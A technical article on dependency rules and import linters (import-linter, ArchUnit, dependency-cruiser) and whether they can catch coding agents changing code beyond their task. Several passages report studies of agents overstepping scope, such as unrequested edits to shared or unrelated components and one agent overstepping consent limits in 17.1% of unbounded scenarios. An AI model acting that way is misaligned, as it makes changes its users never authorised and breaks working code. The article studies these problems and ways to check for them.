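# Architecture boundary rules and import linters as checks on the scope of coding agents' changes

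## Background: intended structure, coding agents and the scope of a task

Architecture boundary rules are machine-checkable statements about which parts of a program may use which other parts. Software teams write them so that the build (the automatic run that assembles and tests the program) fails when somebody adds a connection the design forbids. Tools such as ArchUnit, import-linter and dependency-cruiser check the rules. The idea is decades older than coding agents, the language-model systems that now make many of the changes to real code bases. When asked to fix one thing, an agent sometimes also changes parts of the program unrelated to the request. Teams did not write boundary rules to catch these changes, but the rules already divide a program into named parts, so they look like an easy way to do it. How well they work for this purpose depends on what they protect.

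### Components, imports and dependencies

For example, a small web shop written in Python might keep its code in five folders. The top layer is `api`, which receives requests from customers' browsers and passes them on. The middle layer contains `orders`, which prices baskets and works out shipping; `billing`, which issues invoices; and `notifications`, which sends emails. The bottom layer is `core`, which holds the code that all the others share, including a function that rounds an amount of money to whole cents. Each folder is a component, meaning a named part of the code base that the rules treat as one unit.

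Code in one Python file normally reaches code in another through an import, a line that names the other file and the thing wanted from it. The shop works out its shipping charge like this:

```python
# orders/shipping.py
from core.money import round_money

def shipping_fee(total):
    if round_money(total) > 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The line beginning with `from` is the import, and it makes `orders` depend on `core`. Somebody who changes what `round_money` returns can break the shipping charge without opening the `orders` folder. Changing or even deleting `orders` wouldn't break `core`, because `core` imports nothing from it. The program's dependency graph has an arrow from every importer to whatever it imports.

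The shop's team permits only some of the possible arrows. The `api` component may import anything below it. The three components in the middle may import `core` but not one another, and `core` may import none of the other four. When a customer checks out, `api` gets the total from `orders` and passes it to `billing`, so `billing` doesn't need to import `orders`. "`billing` must not import `orders`" is a dependency rule, and an import that breaks it is a violation. Real rules look much the same, such as "the GUI must not import cmk/base", which Ghimire and Damian (2026) quote in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*.

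### Why teams restrict dependencies

In the classic paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) argued that the benefits of modules depend on where the program is divided, and that having modules does not secure them by itself. Modules should let separate groups work with little communication, let someone change one module drastically without changing the others, and let a reader study the system one module at a time.

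His demonstration was a small program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The first followed the order of processing: a module for input, one for rotating, one for sorting, one for output, and one to run the others. Most programmers would have done it that way, but the modules all depended on how the lines were laid out in memory, so storing the lines differently meant changing every module. In the second version, each module hid one design decision from the rest, a criterion he called information hiding. Only one module depended on how the lines were stored, so a change in storage affected only that module. The two versions could be identical as running programs but still divide the work among people differently, and Parnas accordingly described a module as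 a "responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram".

If each module hides one decision that is likely to change, then a request to change that decision should require edits in only that module, and edits elsewhere need some explanation. Parnas compared his two designs this way, listing likely changes and working out which modules each would affect. A good division into components therefore roughly predicts where the edits for a task will fall. With a poor division, tasks tend to require edits in many modules, so the structure is little help in predicting them.

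Parnas called a system hierarchical when the relation "uses" or "depends upon" puts its parts in a partial order, so no chain of dependencies leads back to where it started. Upper parts are then simpler because they can use lower ones, and a team can remove the upper levels and still have something useful. For example, the shop's owner could reuse `core` in a warehouse program, but if `core` contained a single import of `orders`, the warehouse program would need `orders` too. Parnas noted that a system can be hierarchical without being cleanly divided, and vice versa. Most layer rules protect the hierarchy but don't guarantee that the system is divided into the right parts.

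### Erosion, drift and the comparison of design with code

Designs decay as people change the code. Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, named two forms of this decay. Architectural erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they likened to taking out load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture: people make changes that break nothing in particular but ignore the overall form, until it is hard to make out. Drift tends to leave a system awkward to adapt rather than broken, and it makes later violations easier because people can't follow a form they can't make out. Import rules target erosion. Drift is harder to write a rule against, and an agent's well-meant extra edits could easily be a form of drift.

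Finding erosion requires some way of setting the intended design beside the actual code. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, supplied one that later conformance tools still resemble. An engineer draws the design as boxes and arrows. A program extracts the real connections from the source code, for instance which function calls which. The engineer then writes a map assigning source files to boxes, and a tool uses the map to turn each low-level connection into an arrow between two boxes. Write H for the set of arrows in the drawing and S for the set of arrows obtained from the code. The comparison is simple set arithmetic:

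- convergences, H ∩ S: arrows in both the drawing and the code;
- divergences, S \ H: arrows in the code that the drawing lacks;
- absences, H \ S: arrows in the drawing that the code lacks.

In the main example, a developer who knew Unix memory management well, but not the NetBSD version, tried the method on NetBSD's 250,000 lines of C. He needed seven lines of map for the part he cared about, one of which assigned every file with "pager" in its name to a box called Pager. The source contained more than 15,000 calls, and the tool computed and displayed the comparison in twenty seconds. It found calls from the file system to the pager that he hadn't predicted, and none of the calls he had expected in the opposite direction. He read the unexpected calls and concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, so the divergence was real but apparently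 deliberate. A divergence shows that the code and the drawing disagree, but someone still has to decide which is wrong.

In another case, Murphy and colleagues compared the layered design of a program-restructuring tool with its code, and the divergences included a few modules that broke the layering. Today's dependency rules check for the same kind of problem. The team states which dependencies it forbids, and the build fails when the code contains one. These rules still rely on a map, usually a list of folders, and still can't detect violations in code the map omits. The NetBSD map, for example, left out the input/output subsystem because the developer had no interest in it, so the comparison could find nothing there.

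### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (a project's stored files and their history) to complete a task. A developer gives it a whole task in ordinary language, unlike older assistants, which suggested the next line while a person typed. The agent searches the files, plans, edits, often runs the tests and tries again, then submits a patch, the full set of file changes for that task. Ghimire and Damian cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of active GitHub projects showed traces of agents by early 2026.

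A new programmer learns a project's architecture over weeks, from the code and from conversation, while a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Many teams try to fill this gap with context files, plain-text instructions with names like `AGENTS.md` that the agent loads at the start. These files often list the project's folders and sometimes include dependency rules. They describe the project in general, so the request has to specify the current task and how far the agent may go in doing it.

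### The scope of a task

Task scope means what the person who set the task asked for, or would accept as necessary to it. The second part of this definition matters more, because requests are short and an agent that did only what they literally said would be of little use. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that a model working as an agent is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

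*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives a more detailed version in its instructions for a model that grades agents' behaviour. The instructions define an "effective mandate" as the range of action a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, given the request, any explicit limits, any permissive phrases such as "clean it up while you're in there", and approvals earlier in the session. For a doubtful action, the grader checks whether the task strictly required it, whether a reasonable user who read the whole set of changes would be surprised or annoyed, and whether it crossed a limit the user had stated or only one the user took for granted. If the requested change alters a function's inputs, the agent has to update the places that call the function, and Lim and Neo class these unrequested edits as necessary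 collateral. Refactoring the whole module while fixing one function in it counts as an expansion.

It is hard to judge from a request alone which files an agent should edit. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, distinguishes the files relevant to a task from the files an agent should edit. For example, an agent may need to read the file that defines a web address to understand a request, but must leave the address unchanged. It may also need to change a test file that the request never mentions. On 40 maintenance tasks in one company's Java system, an agent working from the request alone made 56 edits the evaluators did not expect and missed 62 that they did. The study used one repository and one run per task, so it is weak evidence of how often these errors occur. Still, a check that only discourages edits would not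 prevent the missed ones.

Users seldom list what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a list matters, using pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage setting out what the user consented to. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped at a rate of 17.1% without the passage and never with it. The test used traps such as a backup of passwords among rubbish files, which is quite different from an unneeded edit to source code, so the figure doesn't transfer to such edits. But the mechanism plausibly applies to both, in that an agent without a stated boundary has to infer one.

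### Why passing tests does not settle it

Developers usually judge a patch first by running tests, small programs that call the code and compare the results with expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 Python tasks, requires that tests that failed because of the reported problem now pass, and that tests that passed before still pass. These tests don't measure how much else the patch changed. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) points out that a test covers only behaviour that somebody has already written down. A patch can pass every test while breaking a rule that nobody put into the repository.

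In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by agents without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the fact that they also rejected about a third of the human patches the projects had accepted. The reasons they could give included changing and breaking unrelated code, poor style and failure to fix the problem, so the rejection rate does not measure how often agents overreach. The agents also had no chance to respond to review, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind those of late 2026.

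*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measures over-editing more directly and with newer models. The researchers took 7,660 agent patches that had passed their tests, undid each block of changed lines one at a time, and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded, excluding added tests and documentation. When the researchers ran the program with and without these unneeded blocks, 89% of them changed what it did, for example by raising an error on inputs close to those in the task.

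Human developers' patches, graded the same way, contained slightly more unneeded code than the agents' patches, but the agents' patches contained more under a stricter standard that also compares behaviour. Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded code as an upper bound on true excess, because the developer may have wanted a block that no test requires. The share also does not indicate where the unneeded code is. An unneeded block may be three lines below the needed one, in the component the task was about, with no boundary between them.

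### The shop's free-shipping task

Suppose the owner of the web shop gives an agent this task: "orders over 100 euros should ship free, but an order of exactly 100.004 euros is charged". (A percentage discount can leave fractions of a cent.) The task component, meaning the component that the task names or plainly concerns, is `orders`. In the code above, `shipping_fee` rounds the total to 100.00 before checking whether it is more than 100, so the order doesn't qualify. The smallest repair is to compare the unrounded total and delete the now-unused import, which changes one file in `orders`.

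Another agent might follow the import down to `core` and make `round_money` keep three decimals. The order would then ship free, but every invoice from `billing` that passes through the same function might also change, and the tests would still pass if none of them covers invoice rounding. A third agent might repair the comparison properly, then notice the shipping email and rewrite its wording in `notifications`. That patch would also pass the tests, and the owner would learn of the unapproved wording when a customer replied to the email.

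The email is an easy case. The edit to `core` is harder to judge, because shared code is sometimes where a fault lies, and if `round_money` itself had been faulty, the owner would have wanted it repaired there. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the checks that teams build around agents, gives some reason for caution about automating this decision. It reports from experience that deterministic checks reliably catch architectural drift, but that neither they nor reviews by a language model reliably catch unnecessary features and misunderstood instructions. Still, the shop already has a list of its components and a set of rules about them, and in both of the larger patches the agent edited a component not named in the request. The rules govern imports, while the owner's complaint is about edits. Can rules written to protect a structure also show that a patch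 went beyond its task?

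## How dependency rules are written and checked

A dependency checker takes a code base and a file of rules, and returns the dependencies that break the rules. It doesn't take the request behind a patch as input, and it usually doesn't take the patch either, because it examines the whole code base with the patch applied. Import-linter checks Python, ArchUnit checks Java, and dependency-cruiser checks JavaScript and TypeScript. They differ in what they read and in how teams write the rules, but they follow much the same steps.

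### One import, from source file to error message

Import-linter's word for a rule is "contract". The web shop needs only one, in a file called `.importlinter`:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    api
    orders
    billing
    notifications
    core

[importlinter:contract:shop-layers]
name = Shop layers
type = layers
layers =
    api
    orders | billing | notifications
    core
```

`root_packages` lists the folders to analyse. `layers` lists the components from the top of the system to the bottom, and components separated by vertical bars may not import one another, according to Import Linter's *Layers* page. Among five components, there are 20 possible imports from one component to another. This contract permits seven of them (four from `api`, and one to `core` from each of the three middle components) and forbids the other 13.

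Suppose the owner asks an agent to include shipping in the invoice total, and the agent writes this:

```python
# billing/invoices.py
from core.money import round_money
from orders.shipping import shipping_fee

def invoice_total(total):
    return round_money(total + shipping_fee(total))
```

It is the obvious approach, and it works. The team's design would have `api` get the fee from `orders` and pass it to `billing`. The `lint-imports` command runs the check as follows.

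1. Assign files to components. In Python's dotted names, `billing/invoices.py` is the module `billing.invoices`. The name begins with `billing`, so the file belongs to that component. The developer who compared his drawing with NetBSD had to write a map by hand, but here the folders serve as the map.
2. Extract the dependencies. Import-linter leaves this to a library called Grimp, which parses every file without running it. For each import, Grimp can supply the importing module, the imported module, the line number and the text of the line, according to Grimp's *Usage* guide.
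3. Build the graph. Every module becomes a node and every import an arrow. If one module imports another on two different lines, Grimp counts a single dependency.
4. Evaluate the rules. For each of the 13 forbidden pairs, the checker searches for a path of arrows from the importing component to the imported one.
5. Report. The checker prints each path it found and ends with an error, which stops the build.

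For the shop, the relevant part of the output would look like this:

```
Shop layers
-----------

billing is not allowed to import orders:

-   billing.invoices -> orders.shipping (l.3)
```

The message gives the two components, the two modules and the line of the import. The agent in this example edited only `billing`, the component the task was about, but the patch still contains a violation. A patch can also edit other components without adding a violation. If it changes no import and adds, moves or deletes no file, the graph and the verdict stay the same, whatever else the patch contains.

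### What each tool reads

Grimp follows imports only from the packages that the team lists. Its graph can also include outside packages, each as a single node, but not the imports those packages make. If somebody adds a sixth top-level folder, `utils`, to the shop's code and forgets to list it under `root_packages`, Grimp treats it as an outside package. `billing` could then import `utils`, and `utils` could import `orders`, without breaking the contract.

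The team can avoid this by moving all the folders into one parent package, say `shop`, and listing only that package, so that the graph includes every module inside it. If the team also names `shop` as the container of the layers and marks the contract as exhaustive, the check will fail whenever `shop` contains a folder that isn't listed as a layer. Import Linter offers the exhaustive option only for contracts with a container, so the shop's current file, with five separate top-level folders, can't use it.

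ArchUnit works on Java bytecode, the compiled form that the Java virtual machine runs. A team writes its rules as ordinary unit tests that run along with its other tests. ArchUnit builds a graph of classes and records each method call, constructor call and field access from one class to another, which gives more detail than a list of imports. A finding gives the calling method, the called method, and the file and line, such as `SomeService.java:14`. Because ArchUnit needs compiled code, it can't check a half-finished edit that doesn't compile.

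ArchUnit distinguishes between accessing a class and depending on it. An access is a call or a use of a field, so a class that only mentions another as the type of a parameter depends on it without accessing it. A rule that `billing` should not access `orders` is therefore weaker than a rule that it should not depend on `orders`, although the two sound alike.

Dependency-cruiser parses source files, mostly with the JavaScript parser acorn, according to its *Dependency cruiser* readme. It resolves each import to a file path. Each rule pairs a regular expression (a text pattern) for the importing file's path with one for the imported file's path. There is no separate list of components, so the patterns also have to define which files belong to each component.

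Patterns can fail silently. If the team renames the folder `billing` to `invoicing`, a pattern that contains `billing` matches nothing, the rule finds no violations, and the build passes. Import-linter's layers contract, by contrast, breaks when a listed layer doesn't exist, unless its name is in parentheses, which marks it as optional. The default severity can also let violations through. According to dependency-cruiser's *Dependency cruiser rules*, a forbidden dependency produces only a warning unless the rule sets its severity to "error", and only errors make the command fail.

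| | import-linter | ArchUnit | dependency-cruiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Python source | compiled Java classes | JavaScript and TypeScript source |
| Node in the graph | module (file) | class | file |
| How a rule refers to `orders` | `orders` | `..orders..` | `^src/orders/` |
| Chains through other files | part of most contracts by default | not part of the layer rule | only in rules with `reachable` |
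| Location in a finding | both modules, line number | class, method, file and line | paths of the files |

### The kinds of rule

Import Linter's *Contract types* page lists five built-in kinds of contract. Here, x → y means that module x imports module y directly, and x ⇝ y means that a chain of one or more imports leads from x to y.

- Forbidden. The team gives a set A of source modules and a set B of forbidden ones. The contract breaks if x ⇝ y for some x in A and some y in B.
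- Independence. The team lists several components. The contract breaks if x ⇝ y for any x and y in two different components on the list, in either direction.
- Layers. The team puts components in order. The contract breaks if a chain leads from a lower layer to a higher one, or between independent components in the same layer.
- Protected. The team gives a set P of protected modules and a set Q of allowed importers. The contract breaks if x → y for some y in P and some x outside both P and Q. (The team can also stop protected modules from importing each other.)
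- Acyclic siblings. The checker merges each direct subfolder of a package into one node. The contract breaks if the arrows between these nodes form a loop.

Each component c in a layers contract can be given a numeric level, L(c). In the shop, `api` has level 3, `orders`, `billing` and `notifications` have level 2, and `core` has level 1. An import from component c to a different component d is a violation if L(c) < L(d), because a lower layer would be importing a higher one. The shop's middle components are independent, so imports between them are also violations, and the full condition for a violation is L(c) ≤ L(d). The import from `billing` to `orders` is a violation because both have level 2. An import from `api` to `core` is allowed because 3 is greater than 1.

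The direction of allowed imports is easy to get wrong. An older edition of Import Linter's *Contract types* page reversed it in one sentence, stating that modules higher up the list must not import those lower down, although the example underneath was correct.

Ordinary layer rules allow `api` to import `core` directly, skipping the middle layer. Some teams don't want this, because the middle layer is supposed to hide what lies below. Grimp lets them mark that layer as closed, which means any chain of imports from above it to below it has to pass through it.

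Forbidden and protected contracts can express the same restriction but apply differently to components added later. Suppose `core.payments` holds the code that charges customers' cards, and only `billing` should use it. The team could forbid `api`, `orders` and `notifications` from importing it. If somebody later adds a component called `returns`, that component can import `core.payments` until somebody adds it to the list. With a protected contract that allows only `billing`, `returns` has no access until somebody grants it. However, the protected contract checks only direct imports, so `returns` could still reach the card code through a function in `billing`, which is presumably what the team wants.

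Dependency-cruiser gives a team the same choice for the whole code base, through a `forbidden` list and an `allowed` list in its configuration. A dependency that matches any rule in the `forbidden` list is a violation. If the team writes an `allowed` list, any dependency that matches no rule in it is reported as "not-in-allowed", by default as a warning. An `allowed` list takes more work, because the team has to think of every legitimate kind of dependency, but it catches connections that nobody foresaw.

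A third list, `required`, holds dependencies that must exist. One example from dependency-cruiser is a rule that every controller in a web application (a file that handles one kind of request) must import a common base controller. In the terms Murphy and colleagues used for comparing a drawing with code, forbidden rules detect divergences and required rules detect absences. Adding an import can break a forbidden rule, but removing one can't. The reverse is true of required rules, so a patch can break one by removing an import that looked unnecessary.

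### Cycles

A rule against cycles requires the code to be hierarchical in Parnas's sense. The shop's layer rule already guarantees this between components, since every import it permits from one component to another leads to a lower level. A separate rule against cycles is useful where nobody has agreed on layers, or inside a single large component.

The same imports can form a cycle between folders but not between files. In an example from dependency-cruiser, `main/index.js` imports `utl/helper.js`, which imports `main/utl.js`. No file leads back to itself, so there is no cycle between files. But the folders `main` and `utl` depend on each other, so there is a cycle between folders. Dependency-cruiser checks files by default, but a team can switch a rule to folders.

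A cycle also makes it hard to say which import is at fault. In a layers contract the upward import is wrong by definition, whereas removing any one import from a loop of four would break the loop. Grimp has a function that selects imports to remove. It weights the connection between two subfolders by the number of dependencies in it, then looks for a set of connections with a low total weight whose removal leaves no loop. The method is fast but doesn't always find the set with the lowest total. If an agent's patch adds the import that closes a loop, the function may well select an older import in a file the agent never opened. A cycle report alone is therefore poor evidence of which change caused the problem, unless somebody also runs the check on the code from before the patch.

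### Chains of imports

Suppose now that the shop has its `utils` folder, listed under `root_packages` but not among the layers. The agent, having seen the contract break, moves the shipping calculation for invoices to `utils/charges.py`, which imports `orders.shipping`, and makes `billing` import `utils.charges`. Neither import on its own runs between two layers. The contract still breaks, because import-linter searches for paths, and the output shows the whole chain:

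```
billing is not allowed to import orders:

-   billing.invoices -> utils.charges (l.3)
    utils.charges -> orders.shipping (l.2)
```

The search for chains is needed only because `utils` has no layer. If every file belongs to a layer, and every import either stays inside its component or goes to a lower level, then no chain can rise to a higher level. A chain that leaves `billing` drops below level 2 and can't get back up to `orders`. So if the component map is complete, a checker that tests imports one at a time, as ArchUnit's layer rule does, also rules out every forbidden chain. The exhaustive option and the search for chains both guard against files that have no layer, so a team that uses one depends less on the other.

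Chains of imports matter more in a forbidden contract, and they can break it even when the team wants to allow them. Suppose the shop's team decides that `api` should leave all rounding to the components below it, and forbids `api` to import `core.money`. The contract breaks even if no file in `api` contains that import, because `api` imports `orders.shipping` and `orders.shipping` imports `core.money`. The team wants that chain, so it has to set Import Linter's `allow_indirect_imports` option, after which only a direct import breaks the contract. Dependency-cruiser has the opposite default. Its rules test single dependencies, and a rule follows chains only if its target includes the `reachable` condition.

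Import chains also make it harder to trace a finding to the patch that caused it. If `billing` had imported `utils.charges` for years and an agent then added an import of `orders.shipping` to `utils`, the message would begin "billing is not allowed to import orders". This could lead a reader to look for the fault in `billing`, where nothing has changed. The line numbers in the chain are a better guide, because one of them should belong to a line the patch added.

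The list of chains may also be incomplete. When Grimp finds an illegal chain, it temporarily removes it from the graph and continues searching, so it may miss a second chain that shares an import with the first. If several illegal chains have the same length, Grimp may find any of them first, so the output can vary between runs on identical code. This doesn't affect the verdict that `billing` depends on `orders`. But someone who fixes the reported chain may find another on the next run, and someone who compares the lists from two runs may mistake an old chain for a new one.

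### The same layer rule in ArchUnit and dependency-cruiser

If the shop were a Java program with its code under `com.shop`, the equivalent ArchUnit test would be this (without the lines at the top that load ArchUnit itself):

```java
@AnalyzeClasses(packages = "com.shop")
class ShopLayersTest {
    @ArchTest
    static final ArchRule shopLayers = layeredArchitecture()
        .consideringOnlyDependenciesInLayers()
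        .layer("api").definedBy("com.shop.api..")
        .layer("orders").definedBy("com.shop.orders..")
        .layer("billing").definedBy("com.shop.billing..")
        .layer("notifications").definedBy("com.shop.notifications..")
        .layer("core").definedBy("com.shop.core..")
        .whereLayer("api").mayNotBeAccessedByAnyLayer()
        .whereLayer("orders").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("api")
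        .whereLayer("billing").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("api")
        .whereLayer("notifications").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("api");
}
```

The five `layer` lines are the component map. Two dots in a package name stand for any number of further packages, so `com.shop.orders..` covers everything under `orders`. The team states which components may use each one, and the order of the layers follows from those statements rather than from declared levels. Nothing restricts access to `core`, so all the others may use it. `core` may use none of them, because it isn't on any of their lists of allowed users. These rules forbid the same 13 arrows.

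Most ArchUnit rules require classes that meet one condition to meet another. A team can write both conditions itself in Java, so it can state rules that have little to do with layers, such as one that lets only methods with a certain security marking use certain classes. ArchUnit can also take its rule from a component diagram written in PlantUML, a text format. Each box in the diagram has a package pattern, and any dependency between boxes without a matching arrow is a violation. This is very similar to the reflexion models of 1995, except that the check runs with every build and does not report absences, which are arrows with no matching dependency in the code.

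In dependency-cruiser, with the shop's code under `src`, two rules are enough:

```js
module.exports = {
  forbidden: [
    {
      name: "core-stays-at-the-bottom",
      severity: "error",
      from: { path: "^src/core/" },
      to: { path: "^src/(api|orders|billing|notifications)/" }
    },
    {
      name: "middle-layer-only-to-core",
      severity: "error",
      from: { path: "^src/(orders|billing|notifications)/" },
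      to: {
        path: "^src/(api|orders|billing|notifications)/",
        pathNot: "^src/$1/"
      }
    }
  ]
};
```

The first rule covers four of the forbidden arrows, and the second covers the other nine using what the documentation calls group matching. The parentheses in the `from` pattern capture the folder of the importing file, and `$1` inserts it in the `to` part. For a file in `billing`, the rule therefore forbids imports from `api`, `orders` and `notifications`, but not imports within `billing`. Without the `pathNot` line, the tool would report every import between two files in the same folder.

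All three versions express the same design, but they differ in length because the tools have different features built in. Import-linter has built-in support for ordered layers. In dependency-cruiser, the team has to define the order with text patterns, and a mistake in a pattern gives the same result as code with no violations. It is sensible to break each new rule once on purpose to check that the build fails. All three tools can also be set to ignore violations that predate the rules.

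### What the extracted graph leaves out

The graph contains only the dependencies that appear in the code in a form the tool looks for. One component can rely on another in several ways that the tool does not detect, so the graph can omit real dependencies, although the discussion so far has assumed that it includes them.

Some code chooses what to load while it runs. A Python program can call `importlib.import_module` with a name read from a settings file, and Java's reflection can create an object from a class name held in a string. Grimp collects import statements, and ArchUnit collects calls and field accesses, so neither adds an arrow to the dependency graph for a module or class named only in a string. Plug-in systems often load code this way, so the graph can be least complete for programs designed to be extended.

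Dependency injection is more of a borderline case. In the Java shop, `core` could define an interface called `FeeCalculator`, which specifies what a fee calculator must do. `orders` provides a class that implements it, `billing` accepts any `FeeCalculator`, and a framework connects the two when the program starts. `billing` then runs code from `orders` without referring to it. The checker reports no violation, which is correct in one sense, since another module could supply the class without any change to `billing`. Architects often recommend this as the proper fix for a forbidden import, but a change to the fee calculation in `orders` would still change the invoices.

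Components can also depend on each other through data. If `billing` queries the database table where `orders` stores its baskets, renaming a column in that table breaks `billing`. If `orders` announces each paid order as an event and `notifications` listens for it, the two have to agree on the event's name and contents. A dependency checker treats the query and the event's name as plain text, so its graph has no arrow for either dependency. Teams usually choose events deliberately, to keep components apart, while a query on another component's table is more often a shortcut.

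In Python, `billing` can also depend on `orders` through an object it receives. Suppose `api` passes the whole order to `billing` instead of the total, and the invoice code reads `order.discount`. The invoice code now relies on the internal structure of an `orders` object without importing `orders`. In Java, the method would normally have to declare the object's type, and even when it doesn't, the bytecode records which class's method or field it uses. ArchUnit would therefore report a dependency that import-linter cannot find.

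This comparison reverses for constants. If the Java class `Shipping` in `orders` defines a fixed limit of 100 and a class in `billing` uses it, the compiler normally copies the number into `billing` without recording its source. A user called Giorgio reported to ArchUnit's developers that a rule against depending on another package found nothing when the dependency was on a constant. *No architectural violation reported when referring to constants in another module* (SuryaEnjarapu, 2024) describes the same problem with Spring Modulith, a tool that checks module boundaries in Java applications built on the Spring framework. The reply was that for numbers, other simple values and strings, the referring class technically has no dependency left in the bytecode. ArchUnitNET's *Constant Fields* page describes the same limit for C#, where the compiled code contains only an instruction to load a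 piece of text. Import-linter, which reads source, would have reported the import. Java teams that keep settings in shared constants can expect their checkers to miss uses of them.

### Imports that exist only for types

Many programmers now annotate Python code with types so that a separate program, the type checker, can find mistakes before the code runs. To declare that the invoice function takes an `Order`, `billing` has to import `Order` from `orders`. Programmers often put such an import under the line `if TYPE_CHECKING:`. The type checker treats that condition as true, but it is false when the shop's code runs, so Python skips the import.

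Whether an import under `if TYPE_CHECKING:` counts as a dependency depends on what the developer wants to do. It is harmless to someone who wants to use `billing` in another program without `orders`. But it usefully warns someone who wants to change `Order` that `billing` relies on it, and in this example it is the only visible sign of that connection. Grimp counts these imports by default, and Import Linter's `exclude_type_checking_imports` option leaves them out. Grimp detects them by looking for an `if` with the name `TYPE_CHECKING`, and doesn't verify that the name refers to Python's own constant.

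A dependency checker for TypeScript also has to decide whether to count imports that the compiler removes, which are those used only as types and those not used at all. An early release of dependency-cruiser made these imports count only if a team turns on the `tsPreCompilationDeps` option. A team can also make the distinction in a single rule, for instance by forbidding only cycles in which every import remains after compilation, so that a cycle with one type-only import is allowed.

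If two teams have identical code and layers, one can pass the check while the other fails because of a single line of configuration, which sets whether type-only imports count as dependencies. A well-annotated code base may contain hundreds of these imports, so anyone comparing how often agents break dependency rules in different projects needs to know how each project set this option.

### How much real checkers find

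The best measurement of these gaps comes from Pruijt and colleagues (2017), who tested ten tools in *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking*. They listed the ways one piece of object-oriented code can depend on another, then wrote Java test code containing 34 types of dependency. Since they had put the dependencies there themselves, they knew what a perfect tool would report. On average, the tools reported 77% of the dependencies.

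Deliberately varied test cases could be harder for the tools than ordinary code, so the researchers also ran the tools on FreeMind, an open-source mind-mapping program. The tools reported on average 72% of the dependencies within one FreeMind module, slightly fewer than in the artificial test. Results differed widely between tools, and all of them had room to improve. Ten types of dependency were especially hard to detect. The researchers counted how often these types occur in five open-source systems and concluded that they are common enough to matter.

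These figures are nearly ten years old and cover only Java, so they can't be applied to import-linter, dependency-cruiser or current ArchUnit. The average tool of that generation missed roughly one dependency in four, so a passing check from such a tool is weaker evidence than it looks.

If `billing` uses `orders` in several places, the checker needs to detect only one of them for the build to fail, so it can miss a smaller share of forbidden connections than of individual uses. If it detected each use with a probability of 77%, independently of the others, it would miss a connection made of two uses about 5% of the time (0.23 × 0.23) and one made of three uses about 1% of the time. Real misses aren't independent, though. A tool that fails to detect one use of a constant will miss the others too, so it will miss a connection that consists only of constants, however many uses there are.

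Checkers therefore find old, heavily used connections most easily. A patch that newly crosses a boundary may do so with a single call or constant, which a checker will catch only if it handles that type of dependency. A team can test its own checker with a small version of the benchmark's method, adding one deliberate violation for each way its components use one another.

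## Telling new violations from old ones

A dependency checker examines the whole code base, so in an old project most of the violations it reports are unrelated to the latest patch. ArchUnit's user guide warns that teams introducing rules into a grown project often find hundreds or thousands of violations, too many to fix at once. If the web shop is several years old and its check reports 47 violations after an agent's patch, the total doesn't show how many of them the agent added.

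Knowing the count from before the patch helps less than it seems to. If the agent removes one forbidden import and adds another, the count doesn't change. The check has to compare the violations themselves. Write V(before) and V(after) for the sets of violations that the checker finds without and with the patch:

- new violations, V(after) \ V(before): found only with the patch;
- removed violations, V(before) \ V(after): found only without it.

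The checker runs before and after the patch need the same rules, component map and tool settings. If the patch makes the checker count type-only imports, for instance, hundreds of old imports could be reported as new violations.

### Baselines and exception lists

Most teams store a list of existing violations, called a baseline, and have the tool tolerate them, rather than running the checker both before and after a change. Rails at Scale's *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024), on Shopify's use of a boundary checker for Ruby, calls this a way to "declare bankruptcy" on old violations while keeping new ones out. With a baseline B, the check computes V(after) \ B, which is the set of new violations only while B matches V(before).

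In ArchUnit, a team wraps a rule in `FreezingArchRule.freeze(...)`. The first run writes every violation of that rule to a store, by default a set of text files that the team can commit with the code. Later runs report only violations missing from the store. ArchUnit doesn't create a new store unless a setting allows it, because a build server that created one would accept every violation it found.

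Import-linter has an exception list, `ignore_imports`, which the team writes into the contract:

```ini
ignore_imports =
    billing.invoices -> orders.shipping
    billing.refunds -> orders.baskets
```

Each entry exempts one import, or a group of them if it uses Import Linter's wildcards. If the contract follows chains of imports, the entry also exempts every chain through those imports. For example, if the list contains `utils.charges -> orders.shipping`, `notifications` could later start importing `utils.charges` without breaking the contract.

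Dependency-cruiser can write the current violations to a known-violations file. On later runs, it lowers their severity to "ignore", as its source code on Code Climate shows. GitLab's *Frontend package boundaries* describes a variant that keeps a separate list of files for each rule. Presumably, adding a second import that breaks the same rule to a listed file would not fail the build. No build job reports the real number of violations, so GitLab's developers have to set a special variable to see it.

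Packwerk, a Ruby tool from Shopify, keeps a `package_todo.yml` file in each package. Each entry lists a constant that the package shouldn't use (in Ruby, usually a class or module), the kind of violation, and the files that use the constant. The `update-todo` command makes the list match the code.

### When two violations count as the same

Set subtraction works only if the tool can recognise an old violation after the code around it has changed. Each tool compares a few details and ignores the rest:

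| Tool | Details compared | A harmless change that makes an old violation look new |
|---|---|---|
| ArchUnit | text of the finding, without line numbers | a new parameter on the calling method |
| import-linter | importing module, imported module | a new name for either module |
| dependency-cruiser | rule, importing file, imported file | a new name for either file |
| Packwerk | constant, kind of violation, file | a new name for the constant or the file |

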